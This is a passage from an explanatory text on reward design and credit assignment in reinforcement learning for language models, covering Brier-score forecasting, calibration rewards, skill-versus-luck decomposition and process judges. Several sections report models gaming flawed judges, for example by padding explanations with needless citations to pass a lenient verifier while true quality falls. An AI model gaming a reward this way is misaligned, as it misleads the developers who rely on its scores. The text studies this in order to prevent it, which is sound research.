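
### What should a forecaster earn when the event happens once?

The lottery was a bad reward because its outcome had nothing to do with the quality of the attempt. Forecasting also involves a lot of luck, and each event happens only once. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been sound. Grading forecasts as simply right or wrong would also score a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast.

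The *Brier score* instead penalizes a forecast $q$ by $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event's true probability is 70%.

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The overconfident forecast wins seven times out of ten and still does worse on average. If the true probability is $p$, the average penalty is

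$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is luck, which no forecast can change. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Many plausible rules lack it. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, the honest forecaster would average a penalty of 0.42 and the overconfident one 0.30.

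It can take many questions for average scores to show which forecast is better. A forecast of 80% scores better than the true 70% whenever the event happens, and its average disadvantage is only 0.01. It takes roughly 340 independent questions of this kind before that disadvantage is twice its standard error.

### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events. The model read news headlines from before a cutoff date, gave a probability and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It trained on each question once, in chronological order. Repeating questions caused severe overfitting, because the model learned how those events had turned out.

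The division that erased the stated threshold also caused trouble here. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, only 7.9% were. The 70% event shows why. Suppose half of a group forecasts 70% and the other half 100%. These are the advantages of the 100% forecast:

| Algorithm | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |
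| Without the division | +0.045 | −0.255 | −0.045 |

The Brier score protects against overconfidence by penalizing a rare miss heavily. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and loss the same size, so the forecast that wins most often gets reinforced. The algorithm thus introduces outcome bias into a reward that was free of it. He and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bereket and Leskovec that likewise found less overconfidence without the division.

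The corrected methods worked fairly well on 1,265 later questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, a related algorithm, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
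| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model beat o1, then a leading reasoning model, but the market did much better than either. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

Later projects have extended this approach. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents on a live stream of new questions, reports that Jeen and others used the Brier score to train a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 resolved questions and saw notable gains. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the agent has to search for its own evidence. All of its questions have cutoffs after the underlying model's release, so the model can't remember the results, and the market price at the cutoff was between 10% and 90%, so the result was still in doubt. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which gives an unlimited penalty for assigning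 0% to something that happens. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so individual surprises disrupt training less.

Correlated events are a problem that no scoring rule solves. A thousand questions about the same election share much of their luck. If the results have an average correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 10$$

independent questions. A model could then learn to favour one party because that party won once. Training in chronological order may even concentrate the risk, since questions that resolve in the same week often depend on the same news. Test scores have this weakness as well. Confidence intervals that treat 1,265 questions as independent will be too narrow if many of them moved together. A sensible precaution would be to spread training questions over many unrelated subjects and to count clusters of events instead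 of questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Scoring rules also work for questions with known answers, if the model states how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a guess with a 20% chance of being right. Stated with 100% confidence, it earns −0.6 on average. Stated with 20% confidence, it earns 0.04. Guessing still pays slightly, but bluffing doesn't.

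Damani and colleagues proved that the best strategy under this reward is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. The proof holds only if the penalty has a suitable limit, which the logarithmic score lacks. With that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns 0. A forecaster can't do this, because forecasters don't choose the event they predict.

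They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, after removing some of the necessary evidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy would have a calibration error of 0.37 if it claimed certainty every time. The untrained model was already very overconfident, and right-or-wrong training left this overconfidence in place on familiar questions and made it somewhat worse on unfamiliar ones. RLCR largely fixed it on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy, and halved it on unfamiliar ones. In mathematics, calibration rewards reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

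He and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method by discarding RLCR's answers whenever its stated confidence was below the target. Their method scored higher on a measure that weighs right answers against errors with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236), but lower with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.214 against 0.235). RLCR's stated confidences also came only in steps of 0.1, which limits how finely a user can set the threshold. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the RLCR reward by adding the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends it to models that consider several possible answers.

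Good calibration doesn't guarantee truthful answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers falsely and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, and some users will ignore the stated confidence. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A model that recalls answers and writes flawed derivations for them can be 95% confident, right 95% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

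## Can training separate skill from luck using outcomes alone?

A return depends on how promising the situation was, how well the agent chose, and how random events turned out. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows how to split any return exactly into these three parts. It introduces the idea with an example of two people who pick lottery numbers. One wins a million dollars, but both chose equally well, so the difference in their results is entirely luck.

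### Splitting a return into skill and luck

As before, $V(s)$ is the policy's average return from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its average return after taking action $a$ there. Each step changes the expected return twice. When the agent acts, the expectation moves from $V(s_t)$ to $Q(s_t,a_t)$, and this change is the action's advantage, $A_t$. When the environment responds with a reward $r_t$ and a new situation, the expectation moves again, by

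$$B_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

This second change is the environment's surprise. Adding up all the changes cancels the intermediate values and leaves the difference between the final return $G$ and the value at the start. Without discounting of later rewards, this gives

$$G = \underbrace{V(s_0)}_{\text{start}} + \underbrace{\sum_t A_t}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{\sum_t B_t}_{\text{luck}}$$

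In a longer version of the earlier gamble, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble wins a prize one time in ten and otherwise gives nothing. A winner can exchange the prize for 6 or flip a coin for 8 or nothing. If the policy picks each option half the time, the prize is worth 5 on average, the gamble 0.5, and the whole game 0.75.

| Trajectory | Return | Start | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
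| Safe action | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Gamble, win, take 6 | 6 | 0.75 | −0.25 + 1 = +0.75 | +4.5 |
| Gamble, win, flip, get 8 | 8 | 0.75 | −0.25 − 1 = −1.25 | +4.5 + 4 = +8.5 |
| Gamble, win, flip, get nothing | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 − 1 = −1.25 | +4.5 − 4 = +0.5 |

Neither return nor the skill total is a good way to rank trajectories. The trajectory with the highest return contains two bad decisions. Gambling and then taking 6 has a higher skill total than playing safe, because the second decision is available only after winning the gamble. A training algorithm should therefore use the advantage of each decision separately, which is negative for the gamble in every row.

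After any given action, the surprises average zero, so an ordinary policy-gradient update that uses the whole return is right on average. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can bias the update, as it did with the forecasts. Separating skill from luck mainly reduces the number of attempts training needs, which matters most when each attempt is long and expensive.

On a maths question the environment adds no randomness, so the luck term is zero and a correct guess counts entirely as skill. The guess is a good action on that particular question because it earns the reward every time. The split removes only the luck that makes outcomes vary when the agent repeats the same action in the same situation.

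In practice, nobody knows $V$ and $Q$ exactly, so Pan and Schölkopf estimate all three parts together by fitting them to recorded returns. They require the advantages to average zero over the policy's actions and the surprises to average zero over the environment's responses. Meeting the second requirement takes a learned model of how the environment responds, which is hard to build for something like the web.

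### Four ways to reduce the effect of luck

Simpler tools remove some of the luck without a model of the environment.

| Tool | Luck it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline from the same prompt | Getting an easy or a hard task | Several attempts per prompt |
| More attempts from the same start | Random events and the model's own random choices, gradually | A full attempt each time |
| Replaying from an intermediate state | Whatever happened before that state; later luck averages out | Saving and restoring the environment, plus the reruns |
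| The same random events in compared attempts | Events that affect both attempts equally | Control of the simulator's randomness |

GRPO already subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward. In the game above, that baseline is only 0.75, so the trajectory that earned 8 still gets +7.25, although both of its decisions were bad.

It takes many attempts to learn that the gamble is worth only 0.5. Its returns have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so it takes about 50 gambles before the half-point gap between the gamble and the safe action is twice the gap's standard error. Evaluating the game's second decision takes even longer if every attempt begins at the start of the game, because only one attempt in 20 reaches that decision. If the developer can restore the game to the moment after the win, every rerun tests it.

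In a random environment, replaying can mix luck into an action's score if the developer compares the average return from the situation before the action with the average from the situation after it. For the winning gamble, the difference is $5 - 0.75 = +4.25$, which is the gamble's advantage of −0.25 plus a surprise of +4.5. More reruns from those two situations would only measure the same sum more precisely. To isolate the advantage, the developer has to return to the earlier situation and repeat the gamble many times.

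Using the same random events in both attempts of a pair can reduce the number of attempts needed by far more. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a coin flip adds 0 or 100 to the return and the agent's action adds 0 or 1. With separate coin flips, it takes about 20,000 pairs of attempts for the action's effect to reach twice its standard error. If both attempts in a pair use the same flip, one pair shows the exact effect.

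However, the shared random events must vary from one pair of attempts to the next. If every comparison used the same lottery draw, picking the winning numbers would look like skill. Sharing random events also helps less once two attempts diverge, because they may then face different ones.

### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

Hindsight methods use what happened later to judge an earlier action. One version, hindsight credit assignment (HCA), compares how likely the action looks once the later situation is known with how likely it was beforehand:

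$$\frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation, later situation})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the action made the later situation more likely. Another version learns a summary of later events that contains no information about the action, and subtracts the return this summary predicts. In the coin example, the result of the flip would be a good summary.

Counterfactual methods instead estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same random events. Li and colleagues replay an attempt with some of its actions replaced by new ones sampled from the policy. The replay reuses the recorded events until it diverges from the original, then draws new events.

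Replacing one action at a time can give too much credit when several actions depend on each other. Suppose an agent must pick up a key and then open a door to earn 1, and any replacement action fails. Removing either action loses the whole reward, so each appears to be worth 1. Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If $f(Z)$ is how much the return falls when the actions in set $Z$ are replaced, then action $t$ in an attempt with $T$ actions gets

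$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

This averages the action's effect over every order in which the actions could be replaced. The key and the door then get 0.5 each:

$$\phi_{\text{key}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5$$

An exact calculation for 100 actions would need $2^{100}$ combinations, so the method estimates the credits from a sample. On average, these credits push the policy in the same direction as the ordinary return, but they can be much less noisy.

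### A test with a skill branch and a luck branch

Li and colleagues built a 100-step task to test whether algorithms can tell skill from luck. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the correct last action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start decides whether the agent gets a similar reward or nothing, and no later action matters. Apart from a small discount, the skill branch is worth 1 to an agent that knows the right last action, and the luck branch is worth 0.5.

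At first, the branches look equally good because an agent that acts randomly gets the last action right half the time. The luck branch also gives its reward almost immediately, while the skill branch's reward comes about 100 steps after the agent chooses that branch. An agent that drifts towards the luck branch gets fewer chances to learn which last action is right.

The researchers predicted that methods unable to carry credit back over 100 steps would settle on the luck branch. They expected HCA to fail because both branches end in the same observation, which gives no clue about the first choice. HCA did fail, but without added noise, several other methods matched or beat the counterfactual one.

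The counterfactual method beat all ten competing methods once the researchers added random noise to every reward, with a standard deviation six times the difference between the branches (3 versus 0.5). REINFORCE and PPO, two standard policy-gradient algorithms, both failed. A run counted as a success only if the agent reliably chose the best action wherever it mattered, so in some failed runs the agent may not have settled on either branch.

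In another 100-step task, only the first action affected the average reward, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The counterfactual method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. The counterfactual method needed a second, counterfactual run for each attempt, which doubled the work per attempt, but it learned in about a quarter as many attempts.

These are strong results on very small problems. The method needs a simulator it can reset, and Li and colleagues have not yet tested it on standard video-game and robotics benchmarks. It also offers little benefit when rewards are immediate or most actions matter.

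### Finding the decisions that mattered in language-model agents

Language-model agents have a related problem, because GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined early training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. About 65% of the steps in successful attempts made no real progress towards the goal, while 22% of the steps in failed attempts made some.

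GraphGPO combines all the attempts at a task into one map, joining them wherever they pass through the same state. It finds the shortest recorded route from each state to the goal, then compares the steps that leave the same state. A useful step in a failed attempt can therefore earn credit. The method needs no reruns, and the extra calculation takes a fraction of a second per training step.

PROVER, from Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, uses reruns but concentrates them on one short part of an attempt:

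1. A language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
2. The agent restarts eight times from just before those turns and eight times from just after them.
3. If the success rate is higher afterwards, the training algorithm adds the difference to the advantage of those turns.

For example, if two of the eight earlier restarts succeed and six of the eight later ones do, the selected turns get a bonus of 0.5. The language model only selects the turns, and the restart outcomes determine the size of the bonus.

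TRACE, from Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trains search agents without reruns. After each search or page visit, a frozen copy of the starting model measures how predictable the correct answer has become. If $d$ is the remaining gap, based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the basic credit is

$$\text{credit} = \log\frac{d_{\text{before}}}{d_{\text{after}}}$$

A page that halves the gap earns about 0.69, and one that changes nothing earns zero. The total of these credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so extra searches can't inflate it. The full method also passes some credit back to earlier steps, since a search may only list the link that a later step opens. It then adds this credit to the usual reward for a correct answer.

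All three methods beat plain GRPO. The table gives scores in percent.

| Method | Model | Test | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER | Qwen3.5-2B | Average of three benchmarks | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| PROVER | Qwen3.5-4B | Average of three benchmarks | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| TRACE | Qwen3-4B | Average of four benchmarks | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| TRACE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of four benchmarks | 32.5 | 38.1 |
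| GraphGPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 77.9 | 92.7 |
| GraphGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 83.3 | 95.3 |

PROVER's gains depended on using extra runs to evaluate particular decisions and on choosing those decisions well. When Jung and colleagues spent the same number of extra runs on ordinary GRPO attempts, the averages were 53.6 and 59.8, no better than plain GRPO. With the larger model, rerunning from randomly chosen turns averaged 59.7. Under PROVER, the agent generated only 2% to 17% more text than under plain GRPO, depending on the task, because PROVER checked at most one decision per group.

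PROVER introduces a small outcome bias of its own. Suppose the selected turns made no difference and the agent succeeds half the time whether it restarts before or after them. With eight restarts from each point, the measured difference in success rate has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. PROVER keeps positive differences and ignores negative ones, so these useless turns get an average bonus of about 0.1. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. More restarts would shrink it, and subtracting credit for negative differences would remove it for a given choice of turns.

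### Were these environments random?

The training environments had little or no randomness. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on which GraphGPO also did well, is deterministic. ALFWorld and WebShop, an online shop, are closed simulations in which the same action should normally have the same effect. PROVER's third benchmark searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and TRACE also trains on a fixed collection of documents. Three of TRACE's four tests, which are run after training, use the live web.

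The gains therefore show that these methods can separate useful steps from useless ones and average out some of the model's own random choices. They don't show that the methods can handle luck in the environment, and all three would have trouble with the winning gamble.

PROVER compares the situations before and after a decision, so it would give the winning gamble a bonus of about +4.25 if it used the game's returns. Its formula assumes that the selected turns always have the same effect. TRACE credits a search together with what it returned, so a poor query that happened to find the decisive page would earn full credit. GraphGPO uses the shortest recorded route to the goal, so a single lucky success could make a risky state look close to the goal. Cheng and colleagues' proofs assume a deterministic environment.

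Repeating the chosen action as well as what follows it would fix this for PROVER but would require more runs. A good test would be a version of WebShop in which payments sometimes fail at random, or a search task with an unreliable search tool.

### Where outcomes are not enough

For a one-off event, the outcome alone can't separate skill from luck. The bypass patient could expect ten more years without surgery and 13.8 with it, so the decision to operate was worth 3.8 years. If he dies in surgery, he gets 13.8 years less than expected, and if he survives, he can expect 1.2 years more. The decision was worth the same in both cases, but calculating its value requires the 8% death rate, which can't be learned from his result alone.

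Many agents also work in environments that nobody can reset. An agent can't unsend an email, and a customer who has heard one offer won't react to the next as if it were the first. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Chenchen Zhang (2026) warns that feeding a saved transcript back into a model doesn't restore the outside environment. A rerun from the same transcript may therefore start from a different situation.

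Logs alone may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses tool A on half of its tasks and tool B on the rest, choosing by a clue that the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. Tool A might have worked on every task and B only on those where the agent used it, or the reverse. Both possibilities produce the same log, so more entries of the same kind wouldn't show which tool is better. If the developer can safely let the agent choose tools at random on some tasks, the results will show the difference.

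Flawed reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer is a different problem, because rerunning it makes it look better. If a model simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, every rerun from that step is likely to end in the correct answer, 1/4. PROVER would treat the step as neutral or helpful, and TRACE's measure would also favour text that made 1/4 more predictable. Even a perfect estimate of the advantage wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the step does lead to the reward on this question.

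Other questions can expose the flaw. Cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. If the training set contains too few questions like that, the only way to find it is to examine the reasoning.

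## When does judging the process fix the problem?

A reader who understands fractions can reject cancelling the sixes in 16/64, even though the answer, 1/4, is right. But every process judge, whether a person, a model or a program, also makes mistakes. Judging the process helps only if those mistakes do less harm than the mistakes that come from judging by outcome.

A rough test is to compare the two signals' discrimination, which is the rate at which each rewards sound attempts minus the rate at which it rewards unsound ones. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. A judge that passes 85% of sound work and 20% of unsound work has a discrimination of 0.65.

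| Task | Sound attempts succeed | Unsound attempts succeed | Outcome's discrimination | Judge's discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with answers that are hard to guess | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Trading in a noisy market | 52% | 48% | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| A question whose answer the model remembers | 70% | 95% | −0.25 | 0.65 |

The outcome is the better signal in the first row, and the judge is far better in the other two. In the market, the difference in success rates reaches twice its standard error after about 1,250 attempts of each kind, while the judge's verdicts show the difference after about three. On the remembered question, extra attempts only strengthen the wrong habit.

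### What happens when a model trains against the judge

The test applies only to the attempts a model makes now, and training changes those attempts. The model can learn to write whatever a judge wrongly passes, unlike a trader, who can't learn to be lucky.

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are sound, and in each round of training a developer trains the model to copy the new attempts that the judge passes. In one case, the judge passes a random 20% of unsound attempts. In the other, 20% of unsound attempts contain impressive padding, and the judge passes all of those and no other unsound attempts.

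| Judge's mistakes | Sound share at start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Always passes padding | 30% | 65% | 49% | 30% | 8% |

The two judges start with the same discrimination and produce the same results in the first round. After that, the only unsound attempts left in the second case are padded ones. The judge passes all of these and only 85% of the sound attempts, so its discrimination falls to −0.15.

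Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, saw this happen on a task where they could compute every answer's true quality. A short program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model must explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the researchers could work out exactly which features mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed judges and scored its explanations with an exact judge. Before training, the model's explanations scored 0.731 out of 1.

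| What the judge checks | True quality after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|
| Exactly which citations are right | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citations, as read by a language model | 0.865 |
| Only the allow-or-block answer | 0.714 |
| Citations, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The judge in the last row ignores unnecessary citations, so the model learned to add them. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three settled the decision. In the first run, the score this judge gave ended at 0.940, while true quality fell to 0.667.

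Before training, the same judge had looked much better than the answer check. Given two explanations of different quality, the judge preferred the worse one 21% of the time, compared with 50% for the answer check. The answer check did less damage during training partly because almost every attempt already had the right answer, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal.

Random misreading did about as much harm here as leniency, but it also made the judge's scores lower than the true quality, so a developer would not mistake the result for a success. Per ranking error, lenient judges did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 7.3. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the padding judge did worse than the exact one in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The damage was much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 instead of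 about 0.2, and they could not explain why.

They recommend testing a judge on pairs of known quality before training and, if in doubt, choosing a strict one. The test must include bad answers that the model could learn to write, even if it rarely writes them at first. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that a checker's initial error rate didn't predict which runs would collapse.

### The first full comparison

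Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The outcome-based version started from five worked examples and trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based version learned to imitate solutions written by people. Some versions also used a reward model to choose the best of 96 solutions.

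Two raters checked the reasoning behind correct answers. In the table, the low end of each range includes only errors that both raters marked, and the high end includes errors that at least one marked.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only, reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
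| Human solutions, then step feedback, reward model chooses | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |
| Human solutions, then right answers, reward model chooses | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |

The first two versions got about as many answers right as each other, but the outcome-trained version's reasoning was worse. One of its solutions, to a problem about a man who changes his face mask, contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

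The size of the gap between pure outcome training and step feedback is very uncertain because their ranges overlap. The usual summary of the study compares their best results, 12.4% and 3.8%. In the last row, a model that started from human solutions and then trained only on right answers reasoned just as well, so much of the benefit may come from starting with good examples.

Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right, and another on human judgments of the steps. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained model's predictions matched the human judgments on 85% of steps, but matched whether the final answer was right on only 77%. They suspect that recognising a valid step is easier than working out the final answer. Training the policy with the outcome-trained model, instead of rewarding correct final answers directly, cut reasoning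 errors from 12.4% to 5.5%.

A reward model can learn something about sound reasoning from outcomes alone, by finding what successful solutions have in common. This probably works better in subjects like school maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. Where flawed reasoning often succeeds, outcomes are a weaker signal of whether the reasoning was sound.

### Rewarding a sound derivation

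Mang and colleagues tried to remove miracle steps and other flaws by replacing the answer check with a process judge. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what any valid solution must show, whatever its method, such as that a divisor isn't zero. They then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics and used its scores as the reward for Qwen3-4B.

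The rubrics made the judge much better at finding flawed solutions that reached the right answer. On a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the rubric judge scored 0.69. A small model with only a general list of faults scored 0.55, and an existing process reward model scored 0.38.

After training, Mang and colleagues measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini approved. The rate was 26.7% with the answer check and 62.6% with the rubrics. The ordinary success rate, which ignores reasoning, was about 58% with the answer check and 84% with the rubrics.

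| Flaw in solutions with right answers | Answer check | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the model wrote out more steps.

The main weakness is that Gemini both wrote the rubrics and checked the results, so the rubric-trained model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Human checks found no sign that Gemini favoured that model, which makes this less likely. The scoring model also stays fixed during training. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed, and longer training could increase that share if the rubric-trained model learned to produce flaws that the scoring model misses.

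### Requiring a right answer as well

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two signals. Suppose the judge from the first table grades the hard maths task from earlier, where only 5% of attempts are sound. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right, the results are:

| What earns a reward | Sound attempts rewarded | Unsound attempts rewarded | Unsound share of rewarded attempts |
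|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90% | 10% | 68% |
| Judge's approval | 85% | 20% | 82% |
| Both | 76.5% | 2% | 33% |

Requiring both gives the cleanest set of successes by far, although its discrimination of 0.745 is slightly lower than the 0.80 from checking the answer alone. For filtered imitation, the ratio between the two pass rates matters more than the difference. In the noisy market, however, also requiring a profit would cut the judge's discrimination from 0.65 to about 0.35, because it would reject nearly half of the sound trades.

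Several recent methods for tasks with checkable answers use the process score only if the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run that added rewards for good behaviour to the reward for accuracy. Around step 1,302, accuracy was falling while the total reward kept rising. The guide argues that changing the relative weights of these rewards would not solve the problem, and recommends rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is correct. *H²R* (2026) does the same for maths, after finding that 34.2% of incorrect responses would otherwise get high process scores. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Posterior GRPO rewards good reasoning about code only when the finished program is correct.

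*StructReward* (2026) gives a wrong answer in the required format 0.10 and a right one 0.35. Steps that match a reference solution can raise the reward for a right answer to about 1.21. Suppose GRPO uses this reward on eight attempts, of which four are fully sound, two are right by luck and two are wrong. The average reward is about 0.72. The lucky successes get only 0.35, so their advantage is −0.73 and training makes them less likely.

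But suppose two attempts are lucky and the other six are wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so each lucky success gets +1.73, exactly as it would with a plain answer check. The process score therefore can't help when a group has no sound attempt, which happens most often on the hardest questions.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the process score in the opposite situation, when every attempt at a question fails. The answers then give GRPO no training signal, so a process reward model scores the steps instead. Each step also gets credit for the scores of later steps, and the method compares these totals across the group of attempts. If some attempts are right and others wrong, training uses only the answers.

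This addresses missing rewards but not lucky ones, since a lucky success still gets full credit. It does limit the model's opportunities to exploit the judge. The table shows accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Process score only, combined over all steps | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

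The average score across all six benchmarks rose from 24.8% when training on answers only to 27.8% with VeriGate, and most of that gain came from a single maths competition. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on process scores alone did hardly any harm, so the collapse shown in the table isn't inevitable.

Agrawal and colleagues also had a second process model score the trained models on hard problems. The model trained only on process scores scored 0.51 with the process model used in its training and 0.03 with the second one. VeriGate's scores were 0.20 and 0.14. A large gap between judges is a useful warning sign, though two judges may share a weakness.

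Process feedback on failures may be particularly valuable for agents. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of a small model's early attempts at long tasks failed, but 72.2% of the actions in those failures contained something useful. Cheng and colleagues reported that only 22% of steps in failed attempts made progress, but *TRCA* also counts actions that worked without making progress. *TRCA* rewards agents for finding relevant evidence and completing parts of the task, and penalises invalid actions. Part of the reward counts each achievement only once, which limits what an agent can gain by repeating an easy step.

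### When step labels come from later outcomes

A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps. Human labels are expensive, so many developers calculate labels from outcomes. Math-Shepherd and its successors have a model continue from each step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes.

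*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out two versions. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label passes a step if any of them does. If each continuation succeeds with probability $q$, then with eight continuations the hard label passes the step with probability

$$1-(1-q)^8$$

A flawed step from which the model recovers 20% of the time passes 83% of the time, while a sound step on a difficult problem, from which the model finishes correctly 10% of the time, passes only 57% of the time. The soft label would also rank the flawed step higher. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 would get a perfect label of either kind, because nearly every continuation ends in the correct answer, 1/4.

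In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the team that develops Qwen, explain that a process reward model should assess whether a step is correct, but these labels measure how likely the model solving the problem is to succeed from there. They compared process reward models trained on different labels.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Finding the first error | Choosing the best of eight solutions |
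|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, the team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The third column gives a score out of 100 that combines how often a model finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it passes a correct one. Training on human labels gave the highest score, even though there were fewer of them than of any other kind. On the hardest set of problems, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the first error in only 4% of flawed solutions.

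The last column, the accuracy of the chosen answers, barely shows this. The human labels even score below the team's own continuation labels there, and simple majority voting beat all four methods at 66.2%. A test that counts right answers gives full marks for choosing a solution with flawed reasoning and a correct answer, so it can favour a lenient judge. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process models often gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that the models had shifted towards judging outcomes.

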